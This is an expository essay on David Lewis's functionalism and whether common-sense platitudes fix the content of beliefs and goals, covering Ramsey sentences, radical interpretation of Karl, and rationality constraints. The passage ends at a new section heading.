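# Whether Lewis-style functional role platitudes can fix the content of goals and beliefs

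## Defining mental words by the theory they belong to

Beliefs and desires are the states people cite when they explain what someone does. Ann takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Each state has a content, which is what the state is about. The content of Ann's belief is how she takes things to be, and the content of her desire is how she wants them to be. A desire that guides a system's choices is a goal, and a system can have goals in this sense without being conscious.

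Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role, meaning its pattern of causes and effects, whatever the state consists of. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) developed a version in which common knowledge supplies the roles. Everyone knows that thirsty people tend to drink and that people tend to believe what they plainly see, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. Lewis called such commonplaces platitudes and proposed that they define the mental words that occur in them. Philosophers have argued ever since about how much they define. Facts about typical causes and effects may be enough to settle that Ann has beliefs and goals, but it is less clear that they settle what she believes and wants.

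### The behaviourist circle

Lewis's proposal grew out of the failure of logical behaviourism, which held in the early and middle twentieth century that to ascribe a mental state to someone is to describe how that person is disposed to behave. Stich (1983), in *The Theory-Theory*, gives two examples. Carl Hempel analysed "Paul has a toothache" partly as the claim that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures and answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong. Rudolf Carnap analysed "John believes that snow is white" as the claim that John is disposed to respond affirmatively to the sentence "Snow is white" or to a logical equivalent.

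Both analyses are false as they stand. Paul may be rehearsing a part in a play. John may wish to hide his opinions, or may fear that the questioner will hit him if he agrees. The obvious repair is to add conditions, so that John will assent if he understands English, is paying attention, wants to tell the questioner what he thinks, and has no stronger conflicting desire. But each added condition contains another mental word, which the behaviourist had set out to do without.

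Defining belief and desire by the behavior they produce leads to a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief would lead him to take the umbrella only if he wanted to stay dry, and a desire to stay dry would lead him to take it only if he believed that rain was coming. Gilbert Harman, in a passage that George Bealer quotes, concluded that in general a belief disposes someone to act only given certain desires, and a desire only given certain beliefs. So neither word can be defined before the other. The act by itself also does not reveal which belief and desire led to it, since a man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine and want to stay dry, or expect rain and want to get wet.

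In *Perceiving*, Chisholm (1957) traced the circle through one example. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviourist might identify this expectation with a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil and failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones could meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, so the definition has to require that he perceives her to be his aunt. He could also meet her at the railway station while believing he is at the bus terminal, and then her presence would surprise him. He might not look for her, or might want something else more. Each condition added to handle these cases uses another mental word. Chisholm made a similar reply to R. B. Braithwaite, who had suggested that a person believes a proposition if, given that person's "springs of action", he acts in a way that would tend to satisfy them were the proposition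 true. A man might correctly believe that the water is deep at the base of Niagara Falls, want to survive a trip over the edge, and still act in a way that does not help him survive. Braithwaite's definition also relies on the notion of desire, since "springs of action" are desires.

These cases show that belief is tied to behaviour only in combination with other mental states, so a definition that takes the states one at a time will always leave out a term it needs.

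### Role and occupant

In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) kept what he thought was right in behaviourism and dropped the requirement that had made it fail. His opening example is a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Someone who knows nothing about the lock's insides can still define its unlocked state by its role. Setting the combination typically puts the lock into that state, and a lock in that state typically opens when pulled gently. Someone who takes the lock apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, and the lock opens when they line up. Alignment of the slots therefore occupies the role, so for locks of this make, being unlocked is the same state as having aligned slots.

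Lewis thought that a mental state is, by definition, whatever occupies a certain causal role. If physiologists find that a certain neural state occupies that role, it follows, without any further decision, that the mental state is that neural state. The role consists of the state's typical causes and effects, which allows for exceptions. A perfect actor can behave for life as if in pain without feeling any, and a total paralytic can be in pain and never show it. Both cases refute a definition that ties pain strictly to behaviour. A definition by typical causes and effects can pick out the state from its ordinary occurrences, so the state may sometimes occur without its usual effects.

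The lock has only one state to define, but mental states come in families whose members cause one another. A behaviourist could use one mental word to define another only if all of them could be ordered so that each was defined using only earlier ones. Belief and desire cannot be ordered this way. Lewis answered that a whole family can be defined together, because it is the whole pattern of causes that must match the world.

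### The detective and the method

Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) introduced the technique with a murder story. A detective tells the household that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Among other things, he says that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda seventeen years earlier, and that Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night Y planted a time bomb in the attic, and about a quarter of an hour afterwards X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room.

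The detective's listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way, and he never explains them. They understand the names by the end of his story because X is whoever did the things he attributes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. If they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. It would make no sense to accept the discovery and still ask who X was.

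The general method, which Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, had already set out for scientific theories, goes through the same steps. Take a theory that introduces some new words, t₁ to tₙ. These are its T-terms, the words it defines. Every other word in the theory is an O-term. The "O" does not stand for "observational": an O-term is any word that speakers understood before the theory came along. Write out the entire theory as one long sentence, the postulate, with t as shorthand for the whole list of T-terms:

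T[t]

Then replace each T-term with a variable of its own, which leaves a formula with no new words in it:

T[x]

An n-tuple is an ordered list of n things. If a given n-tuple makes the formula true when its members take the places of the variables in order, it is a realisation of the theory, as the triple of Plum, Peacock and Mustard is of the detective's. The claim that the theory has at least one realisation is its Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

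∃x T[x]

The Ramsey sentence begins "there are things such that" and then states the theory without its special words. A sentence in the old vocabulary follows from the Ramsey sentence if and only if it follows from the postulate, so the theory keeps all its predictions without those words.

Lewis asked for one thing more. A person who hands out names presumes that there is exactly one bearer for each, so the theorist has implicitly claimed that the theory has exactly one realisation:

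∃y ∀x (T[x] ↔ x = y)

If the claim is true, the T-terms name the members of that one n-tuple. If nothing realises the theory, or comes near to doing so, they name nothing, as "phlogiston" names nothing; and Lewis at first gave the same verdict where several n-tuples realise it, though he later softened it. Put together, this yields an explicit definition, in which the symbol ι means "the one and only":

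t = ιx T[x]

Carnap had proposed, more weakly, that the T-terms name the members of some realisation of the theory, if it has any. His proposal doesn't specify which realisation, and Lewis wanted the new terms to be as fully meaningful as the old ones.

A toy theory of Ann shows how the circularity disappears. Let b be her belief that it will rain and d her desire to stay dry, and let the theory have three clauses: dark clouds overhead tend to cause b; a recent soaking tends to cause d; b and d together tend to cause Ann to pick up an umbrella. The Ramsey sentence is that there are states x and y such that dark clouds tend to cause x, a recent soaking tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause Ann to pick up an umbrella. If exactly one pair of her states fits, b is the first member of the pair and d is the second. The definition of b still depends on there being a state like d,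 but it refers to that state only as "some y" with certain causes and effects, so no mental word remains on the defining side. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), calls defining the words together in this way "a package deal".

### Which platitudes, and how many of them must be true

For the mind, the theory is common-sense psychology and the T-terms are the names of mental states. Lewis suggested collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another. Their common form is that someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives certain stimuli "tends with so-and-so probability to be caused thereby" to enter further mental states and make certain movements. Lewis also included platitudes that classify mental states, such as that toothache is a kind of pain. He allowed only platitudes that are common knowledge, because he took the meanings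 of ordinary words to be common knowledge.

Lewis called the story that a prehistoric genius invented the theory a myth, but a good one if mental words now mean just what they would mean had it been true. He offered modest evidence that the myth is good. The platitudes strike many people as true by definition, and behaviourism, despite its faults, strikes many as nearly right. Both impressions make sense if the myth is a good one.

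Choosing what to put on the list is harder than the word "platitude" suggests. Nolan, in *Platitudes and Metaphysics* (2005), finds that philosophers' uses of the word range from a very loose sense, which covers every sentence about the subject that people accept, to a strict one, which covers only sentences a person must accept to count as understanding the term being defined. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions contribute to them. By 1994 Lewis himself had withdrawn the idea that the platitudes could simply be gathered from common sayings. He compared common-sense psychology to knowledge of grammar, since people can tell which explanations of conduct conform to it but cannot recite its principles. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes a letter in which Lewis says that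 a principle qualifies if an ordinary person, on having it explained, would recognize it as something he had believed all along. This gives the definition far more to draw on than common sayings, but also makes it harder to check, since no one has written the theory down.

Some of the platitudes are bound to be wrong, so a postulate that joined them all with "and" would be false of everyone. Lewis therefore used what he called a cluster, in which the postulate requires most of the platitudes to be true but doesn't specify which. It uses "or" to join every conjunction of most of the platitudes. If there were ten platitudes and the threshold were eight, any of forty-five groups of eight would be enough.

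Near-realisation offers a second kind of tolerance. Suppose the detective got one detail wrong, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37. His story is then strictly true of nobody, but his listeners would hardly conclude that X, Y and Z did not exist, because a slightly corrected story is true of exactly one trio. Lewis let the names refer to the nearest realisation, provided that it is near enough and has no equally near rival. He conceded that the notion is hard to analyse, and he gave no measure of nearness. One might count satisfied clauses, or give the important ones more weight; Nolan describes the weighing of platitudes as more of an art than a science. Lewis also recognised borderline cases. He thought it indeterminate whether the old chemical term "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen or to nothing. He was confident that common-sense psychology is closer to the truth than phlogiston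 theory. If he was wrong, the mental words may all fail to refer, since on his account either all of them refer or none do.

Lewis observed in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that a stronger theory runs a greater risk that nothing realises it and a smaller risk that more than one thing does. Clustering weakens the postulate, so it reduces the first risk and increases the second.

### Causation as old vocabulary

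Several of the main objections to Lewis depend on the fact that his method treats causal words as O-terms. When the detective claims that one thing happened because of another, Lewis counts "because" among the words the audience already understood, along with "it is a law that". The same goes for "causes" and "tends to cause" in the platitudes. Variables replace "belief" and "desire", but the causal words stay in place.

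Because "causes" is not a T-term, a realisation of common-sense psychology must consist of states that cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the ordinary sense of the word. If "causes" were a T-term, a variable would replace it too, and the Ramsey sentence would be far weaker, requiring only that some relation among some items form the right pattern.

In 1970 Lewis responded to an early form of this worry, John Winnie's proof that no scientific theory can have just one realisation. Lewis accepted the proof as sound but denied that it applied to his account, because Winnie had allowed certain old words, or O-terms, to change their application from one realisation to the next. "Is bigger than", for instance, could keep its usual meaning for observable things but take on a new one for unobservable things. Lewis replied that words which apply to both sorts of thing are common, and that he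 saw no reason to let their meaning drift. He also thought that we need only understand an O-term, which we can do without knowing how to analyse it. He could therefore rely on "cause" without a theory of causation, though anyone who wants to resist his conclusions has reason to ask whether he was entitled to do so.

States and other properties also differ in how natural they are. Things that share a perfectly natural property, as mass may be, are exactly alike in that respect, whereas being a club or a tub or a pub, to use Lewis's example, groups miscellaneous things together. How many realisations a theory has may depend on whether such miscellaneous groupings count.

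### Input, output and internal clauses

Lewis's general form for a platitude has places for stimuli, for movements and for mental states on both sides of the causal link. Many platitudes leave some of these places empty, and it is useful to sort them by which places they fill. *Moral Functionalism* (Jackson and Pettit 2023) provides labels for this in its account of moral words, which is modelled on functionalism about the mind. For the mind, an input clause goes from the surroundings to a mental state, an output clause from mental states to behaviour, and an internal clause from mental states to other mental states.

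| | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| **Input clause** | Having an elephant in front of one's open eyes tends to cause the belief that an elephant is there. | Going a long time without water tends to cause a desire to drink. |
| | The sound of rain on the roof tends to cause the belief that it is raining. | Touching a hot pan tends to cause a desire to let go of it. |
| **Output clause** | Someone who believes that it is raining, and wants to stay dry, tends to take an umbrella. | Someone who wants coffee, and has no stronger desire to avoid it, tends to order some when a waiter offers it. |
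| | Someone who believes that the bridge is unsafe, and wants to live, tends to stay off it. | Someone who wants the salt, and believes that it is within reach, tends to reach for it. |
| **Internal clause** | Someone who believes that everyone on a certain flight died, and learns that the prime minister was on it, tends to believe that the prime minister is dead. | Someone who wants to visit New Zealand, and comes to believe that the trip requires a visa, tends to want a visa. |
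| | Someone who believes that all Italians love pasta, and learns that Sven is Italian, tends to believe that Sven loves pasta. | Being in pain tends to cause a desire to be out of pain. |

The output clauses for belief mention desires, and most of those for desire mention beliefs. Behaviourist definitions were circular in the same way, but the circularity is harmless here because the theory defines its mental terms together. In some mixed platitudes, a stimulus and a mental state together produce both a movement and a new mental state.

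The input and output clauses must avoid mental words, but ordinary descriptions of action are full of them. Saying that a footballer kicked the ball to her teammate already credits her with a purpose. Measuring the angle of her knee would avoid mentioning a purpose, but such measurements aren't part of common sense. Lewis instead used a conditional description, on which her body moved in such a way that, if there had been a ball in front of her and a teammate some way off, the ball would have come within the teammate's reach. Ordinary people can recognise this as correct, and it would be equally true of a mindless machine that moved the same way. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* uses Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's phrase "arm's length" for the way common-sense functionalism generally describes inputs and outputs. The theory's clauses mention elephants and umbrellas rather than the retina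 and muscles, which a physiologist would mention.

The three kinds of clause are unevenly spread across mental states. A pricking pain in the finger has a standard cause, a pin going in, and a standard effect, the finger jerking back. Stich points out that most beliefs have neither. No particular stimulus typically produces the belief that Mozart was a Freemason, and people who hold it do nothing in particular as a result. A definition of such a belief has to rely on internal clauses, most of them about inference, and there are endlessly many of these. Someone who believes that Niger is west of Mali, and comes to believe that if it is, it has over a million inhabitants, will tend to conclude that it has over a million inhabitants. The same holds for two million, or any other number.

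Lewis gave the beginnings of an answer in a 1972 footnote. He proposed treating belief as one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers, so that the theory doesn't need a separate state with its own name for every possible belief. The platitudes then contain variables for propositions. One clause covers all of Stich's inferences about Niger: for any p and q, someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, tends to believe q. *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward 1985) states a principle of action in this style, about anyone who desires that p and believes that an action of kind K will bring it about that p. Using variables makes the theory finite where common sense has a general rule. Stich doubted that common sense has such a rule for every inference it recognises, particularly the inductive ones.

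### Which state is a belief, and what the belief is about

Pain suits Lewis's method well because, on the ordinary view, there is little more to find once someone has found the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing. With belief, someone has to find both which state is the belief, as opposed to a desire, a perception or something non-mental, and what the belief is about. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes that it will snow tomorrow and someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow take the same attitude to different propositions. What makes a state an attitude to one proposition rather than another is a further question.

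Suppose engineers open up a robot and find two stores of symbols. The sensors write entries into the first store, where entries also combine to produce new ones. Entries in the second store remain until a certain kind of entry appears in the first, and then they disappear. The two stores together control the wheels and arms. The engineers would have good reason to think that the first store holds the robot's beliefs and the second its goals. But they would still have to find out whether a given entry in the first store is about rain, snow or the charge in the battery.

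Lewis had reservations about this picture. Elliott reports that he considered inner symbols a plausible guess about the brain but not part of common-sense psychology, and that he often preferred to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit that has content. Lewis also thought that contents are labels people attach to states to keep track of their causes and effects, as they attach numbers to temperatures, and that a state does not play its role because of a content it already has. He looked to the platitudes for the rule for choosing these labels too, above all to the presumption that people are more or less rational. Numbers work as labels for temperatures because, once someone has chosen a unit and a zero point, only one assignment of numbers matches the relations among temperatures. Lewis and his critics disagree about whether the causal relations among a system's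 states come close to fixing an assignment of propositions that tightly.

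## Lewis's view: the platitudes fix content through rationality

If belief is one state that relates people to propositions, as Lewis suggested in 1972, then a platitude about belief applies to every proposition, and changing the content assigned to one state affects the others. Suppose someone claims that the state dark clouds produce in Ann is a belief that the day will stay dry. She still picks up her umbrella when she is in that state, so the desire that combines with it can hardly be a desire to stay dry. Perhaps she wants people to see her carrying an umbrella. But she tends to have this desire after a recent soaking, and it also leads her to wait in doorways until the rain stops, which wanting to be seen with an umbrella does not explain. Each reinterpretation requires another and makes Ann harder to understand.

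Lewis's case that the platitudes settle content relies on this effect. An assignment of beliefs and desires has to make sense of a person's evidence and conduct together, and he thought few assignments could. He held that making sense in this way is part of what it is to have those beliefs and desires, an idea philosophers call constitutive rationality.

### Karl and the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, and the mass and charge of every particle in his body. They also include his history and how his states cause, or would cause, one another. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes and wants, and what his sentences mean.

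The interpreter is only a dramatic device. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out. He assumed that these facts determine Karl's beliefs as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could never differ in their beliefs. Any question the physical facts leave open about one Karl's beliefs is also open for the other.

A description of particles does not include beliefs, so the interpreter needs principles that connect the two. Lewis took these from common-sense psychology, the theory that defines mental terms. People who use this theory also commit themselves to the factual claim that nearly every human being has a system of beliefs, desires and meanings that more or less conforms to it.

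### The six constraints

Lewis listed six principles, but warned that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others. Two of them do most to fix the content of beliefs and desires.

By the Principle of Charity, an interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. In a crude version, these are the interpreter's own. Lewis preferred a version that allows for the life Karl has led. There must be some common method of learning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If everyone Karl met told him that whales are fish, the interpreter should credit him with believing it. There must also be some common set of basic values that would yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. The match is only rough because upbringing changes people. For example, Karl may or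 may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel.

The Rationalisation Principle connects Karl's attitudes with his behaviour. If his arm goes up at a certain time, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good thing to do then. Lewis hoped to state this with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values Karl places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability he gives that outcome if he does the action. What Karl does should have an expected utility at least as high as that of any alternative. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement described without mental words, as with the footballer's kick.

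Lewis counted decision theory as common sense, though it may look too technical, because without its frills it only works out the consequences of some well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire and choice. This is plausible for the general idea that people do what they expect to serve their aims, but less so for exact numerical probabilities, which Lewis himself later called unrealistic.

The remaining four principles concern language. Karl speaks Pig Latin, and one of his sentences is "Ionlay!" For this to mean that a lion is present, the Principle of Truthfulness requires that Karl want to avoid uttering it unless a lion is there, believe that a lion is there when he hears it, and expect much the same of the people he talks to. The Principle of Generativity is that a finite and reasonably simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all his sentences, so that one rule for "and" covers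 every sentence containing the word. The Manifestation Principle is that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he can be brought to say. If he believes that snow is white and has no reason to hide it, someone should be able to get him to utter "ownsnay isyay itewhay". The Triangle Principle is that Karl's beliefs should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. If his sentence and "snow is white" have the same truth condition, he cannot be confident of one and doubtful of the other.

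Lewis preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, using Charity and Rationalisation and treating his speech as just more behaviour to make sense of. Only then does the interpreter work out what Karl's words mean. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work prompted the essay, had started from the sentences that Karl holds true and worked out their meanings and his beliefs together. Lewis thought Davidson's problem might have many solutions even if his own had few, because Davidson's leaves out most of what Karl does without speaking. On Lewis's order, content does not depend on language, so a creature without language could have beliefs about rain.

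The essay left open how many solutions there are, but Lewis was convinced that no two assignments of belief and desire could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect fits, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He did accept that different grammars might fit Karl's language equally well. He also accepted that where no assignment satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises might do equally well, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

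This protects the theory against a certain kind of counterexample, but any constraint added in response to one must already be part of common-sense psychology. Otherwise something other than the platitudes would be fixing what Karl believes.

### Fitting contents to causal roles

Lewis added further constraints. Elliott pieces together his mature theory from articles and letters written over several decades, and divides it into principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of fit match contents to causal roles. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. If round things before the eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for being the visual experience of something round, and it should typically lead to the belief that something round is there.

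For whole systems of belief and desire, Lewis gave a deliberately simplified model. Let a possible world be a complete way things could be. A function P gives each world a probability, and a function U gives each world a utility, a number for how desirable it is. When evidence e arrives, the probabilities change to P(· | e), the probabilities given e, and U stays as it was. The expected utility of an action a is then:

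V(a) = Σ P(w | a and e) × U(w), summed over all worlds w

A state has the content ⟨P, U⟩ only if any evidence e that might arrive would lead to a state with the content ⟨P(· | e), U⟩, and the resulting behaviour would have an expected utility at least as high as any alternative's.

The words "every piece of evidence" add a great deal. Suppose Ann is in a state from which dark clouds would lead her to take her umbrella and a clear sky would lead her to leave it at home. Suppose too that an umbrella always keeps her dry and has no effect on the weather. Three assignments of content give these results:

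| Assignment | Probability of rain after clouds / clear sky | Utility of being wet / dry with umbrella / dry without | Expected utility after clouds: take / leave | Expected utility after clear sky: take / leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds mean rain, and she wants to stay dry | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0 / 8 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 9 |
| Rain is likely whatever the sky, and she wants to stay dry | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0 / 8 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
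| Clouds mean dry weather, and she wants a soaking | 0.1 / 0.8 | 10 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 8 |

If today is cloudy, all three make sense of what Ann does today. But she would not take the umbrella on a clear day, as she would if she expected rain whatever the sky looked like. So what she would do in circumstances that never arise helps to fix what she believes now.

Elliott thinks that critics often miss this because they treat Charity and Rationalisation as separate tests. He discusses a version by Anandi Hattiangadi that treats the principles as voters. One voter ranks interpretations by how well they fit Karl's evidence, another by how well they fit his behaviour, and a third by how natural their contents are, and the best compromise wins. None of these votes depends on what Karl would have done given different evidence. Yet someone may fear clowns all his life without meeting one, and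 his fear consists partly in being disposed to run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. For Lewis, evidence and behaviour belong to a single causal role, so an interpreter can't score them separately.

Other critics suspect that the account is circular. Karl's evidence depends on what he experiences, and people sometimes see what they expect to see, so an interpreter would apparently need to know Karl's beliefs before identifying his evidence. Elliott replies that Lewis defined experiences together with beliefs and desires. A state that round things typically cause is not an experience of roundness if it never leads to the beliefs and actions expected of someone who had seen something round. Elliott says the same about a person's options, using J. R. G. Williams's example of an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. Rationalisation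 alone could never exclude this interpretation, since an action with no alternatives is trivially the best one. But hardly anyone who started with reasonable beliefs and had a normal run of experience would end up so certain.

These replies show that the circle is harmless in a definition, for the same reason that Lewis could define "belief" and "desire" together. They leave open how many assignments remain possible when everything must be interpreted at once.

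### Limits on what anyone could believe or want

The assignment on which Ann wants to get soaked fits her behaviour on both kinds of day. More of her behaviour would count against it, since someone who wants to get soaked should not run indoors when it rains. But an interpreter could explain the running by adding another peculiar desire, and could keep adding desires to explain further behaviour. Lewis conceded that the principles of fit can be expected to leave content badly underdetermined.

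The principles of humanity are meant to make up the shortfall by restricting which contents a person is likely to have, whatever the causal roles of that person's states. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis described these restrictions as part of common-sense psychology. Some concern basic desires, the things people want for their own sake. Tastes differ, but a basic craving for a saucer of mud, an example he took from Elizabeth Anscombe, would be unintelligible. Others concern which hypotheses people find believable before seeing evidence, and so which ones they readily accept when a prediction comes true. Others limit how contrived a content can be. For example, interpreters should not attribute to anyone a basic desire for a long life if he was not born on a Monday, and for a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was.

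Ann's supposed love of soakings is odd but intelligible, as Gene's singing in the rain shows. It is harder to believe that she takes dark clouds as a sign of dry weather, because she has seen rain fall from them all her life. To keep doing so, she would have to learn from experience in a way that almost nobody does. All these restrictions are presumptions, which sufficiently strange behaviour could override.

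Lewis called all of this rationality, and admitted that he was stretching the word. The restrictions seem to belong to common sense. People who hear that a man wants a saucer of mud ask what he wants it for, and if he wants it for nothing, they suspect that they have misunderstood him. This supports the claim that platitudes limit content directly as well as through causal roles. But Lewis never spelled the limits out. According to Elliott, he only sketched the principles of fit and said even less about humanity, which has to decide between assignments with equal fit.

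### The whole system as the unit

In the probability model, P and U describe everything Ann believes and wants at once, which suits Lewis's preference for treating the whole system as the unit that has content. The system may or may not divide into separate beliefs, each with its own content.

He explained the point with a sheet of paper that contains, among other information, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. If the sheet is covered with sentences, someone may be able to tear out a snippet with only that information. If it is a map, any snippet that shows this also shows that the two suburbs are adjacent and that a street runs along the border. Beliefs in a map-like mind would not come in separate pieces. A person would have beliefs the way people have the blues, and it would make no sense to speak of having just one. It could still be true that someone turned east because he believed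 Collingwood was that way, but the cause would be a whole system according to which, among other things, Collingwood lies to the east.

Lewis argued against an imaginary opponent he called Strawman, who thinks common-sense psychology is committed to a language of thought. On this view, inner words refer to whatever outside things they are suitably connected to, and inner sentences get their contents from their words. Lewis did not count inner symbols as part of common-sense psychology, so his platitudes can fix contents only from the role of the whole, not from the meanings of inner words.

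In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) agrees that common sense is neutral here but doubts that Lewis could remain neutral. Lewis's fullest reply to the threat of indeterminacy is a theory about language. It assigns referents to the words of a person's total theory so that the theory comes out as true as possible, while favouring reasonably natural referents. Stalnaker does not see how to turn this into a theory of thought without positing inner words. The model with P and U partly answers him, because it assigns probabilities and utilities directly to states and needs no such words. But it also makes the job of the principles of humanity harder to define, because a word's referent can be more or less natural, whereas the model still needs an account of what makes an entire probability distribution reasonable.

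### Contents about oneself

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) withdrew his 1974 description of Karl's attitudes as relations to propositions. For Karl, believing that he himself is a fool differs from believing that Karl is a fool, because he might think that he is a fool and Karl isn't, and conclude that he must not be Karl.

Such contents are *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis argued that someone could know everything about the things that make up the world and still not know which of them he was. Anybody can know that David Lewis is David Lewis, but only Lewis could know what he knew when he thought "I am David Lewis". He proposed that the content of such a belief is a property the believer ascribes to himself. Karl ascribes to himself the property of being a fool. Someone who thinks that it is now time for lunch ascribes to himself,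 or to his present stage, the property of being located at lunchtime. Lewis extended the proposal to impersonal beliefs by what he called a cheap trick. To believe that square pegs won't fit round holes is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where they won't.

Lewis had two reasons for putting these contents first, both based on the role of rationality in his theory. He illustrated them with Pierre, a character invented by Saul Kripke. Pierre has heard of a pretty city called "Londres". He also knows a city that he finds ugly, and he doesn't realise that both are London. In one sense he believes that London is pretty and also that London is ugly. Yet he is a good reasoner, and no amount of careful thought would reveal the conflict to him, because he lacks the information that he is connected with one city in two ways. An interpreter who applied the standards of rationality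 to his beliefs about London would wrongly find a mistake in his reasoning.

The other reason concerns Pierre's behaviour. Suppose he could board a bus to London for a week of sightseeing. Knowing that he believes London to be both pretty and ugly doesn't help predict whether he will get on, but knowing whether he thinks the bus is going to the city he has heard of as "Londres" does. Beliefs and desires guide action under descriptions like this one, so an account based on making sense of action has to assign the contents these descriptions give.

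Ordinary reports of belief often work differently. In Elliott's example, Karl watches somebody sneak through the shadows and can't tell that it is Bernard. His belief that the person in front of him is sneaking about explains what he does next, but someone who knows it is Bernard may say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about. Lewis treated this report as combining the narrow content of Karl's own belief with a fact about whom he happens to be looking at. The resulting content is wide because it depends on Bernard. Philosophers who think that outside connections are basic to content reject this explanation of wide content in terms of narrow content. If Lewis was right, the platitudes don't have to yield the content of an ordinary belief report directly, so a mismatch between that content and what they do yield is no objection to them.

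### Interpreting the state instead of the person

A theory on which beliefs are whatever makes sense of behaviour sounds like behaviourism, and many readers have taken the essay on Karl that way. Lewis came to agree that the essay was too behaviouristic, and explained that he had conceded too much to find common ground with Davidson.

According to a behaviourist, a subject has whichever beliefs and desires would best make sense of how the subject is disposed to behave. Lewis applied the same test to an inner state, which must really exist in the subject and cause behaviour. That state is whichever system of beliefs and desires would best make sense of the behaviour it typically causes.

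A man who is resolved, whatever happens, to act as if he believed in God has all the dispositions of a believer, so a behaviourist has to call him one. Lewis could instead interpret the man's state by its effect in most people, which is to keep them away from church. Similarly, a total paralytic may be in a state that typically makes people reach for water. But if stories about mental states break the usual rules too often, the states in them no longer deserve their names, and to that extent, Lewis said, behaviourism was right.

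Behaviourism also influenced how people read Lewis. In the middle of the twentieth century, decision theorists proved representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, some assignment of probabilities and utilities yields exactly those preferences. Under strong enough conditions, only one assignment does. Some critics think Lewis needed such a theorem and a way to infer preferences from choices, and they point out that real people's preferences don't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

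Elliott answers that Lewis needed neither. The conditions that guarantee a unique assignment are stronger than anything in common-sense psychology, and Lewis did not try to derive beliefs from preferences alone. Choices also don't simply reveal preferences. Elliott imagines Karl cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. Karl would most like to change lanes, would next prefer to continue and let the other rider go round him, and would least like to stop. Yet if he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might stop rather than continue, because that new evidence might change his beliefs by making him suspect that the other rider couldn't change lanes either.

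With this defence, Lewis avoids an unrealistic assumption but loses the uniqueness that the theorems would have provided. If preferences alone don't determine what a person believes and wants, then evidence, the causal roles of inner states and the principles of humanity have to determine the rest.

### People who are not ideally rational

People forget things, reason badly and hold conflicting beliefs. If having beliefs and desires required ideal rationality, nobody would have any. Lewis noted that everyone knows people fall short of this ideal, so the platitudes already allow for it. He thought that common-sense psychology could be a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". It would then describe creatures who mostly do what serves their desires and mostly respond sensibly to evidence, and a typical human being would fit the description as it stands.

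Lewis had a second reply if common-sense psychology did set the standard of rationality too high. He let names refer to near-realisations, so the states of ordinary people could still imperfectly occupy a role defined for an ideally rational agent.

Elliott thinks that critics overlook both replies when they describe Lewis as choosing whichever interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. The best interpretation is the one that comes closest to what common sense would lead us to expect, including a normal amount of error. People sometimes act foolishly, and an interpretation that assigned a clever reason to every mistake would get them wrong. Lewis treated the exact rules of probability as a good reconstruction of standards that people would like to meet, but meeting them takes enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts.

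Allowing Ann some lapses, however, makes the assignment on which she expects rain whatever the sky looks like available again, since an interpreter could say that she forgets her umbrella on clear days. Lewis could reply that her forgetting would then be suspiciously regular, and that an assignment on which she responds to the sky fits better. This reply works for Ann because one assignment clearly fits better than the others. For the compulsive thief, who takes things he seems not to want, every assignment departs from the platitudes somewhere, and Lewis allowed that several might be equally good.

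## The view that content depends on causes and history outside the system

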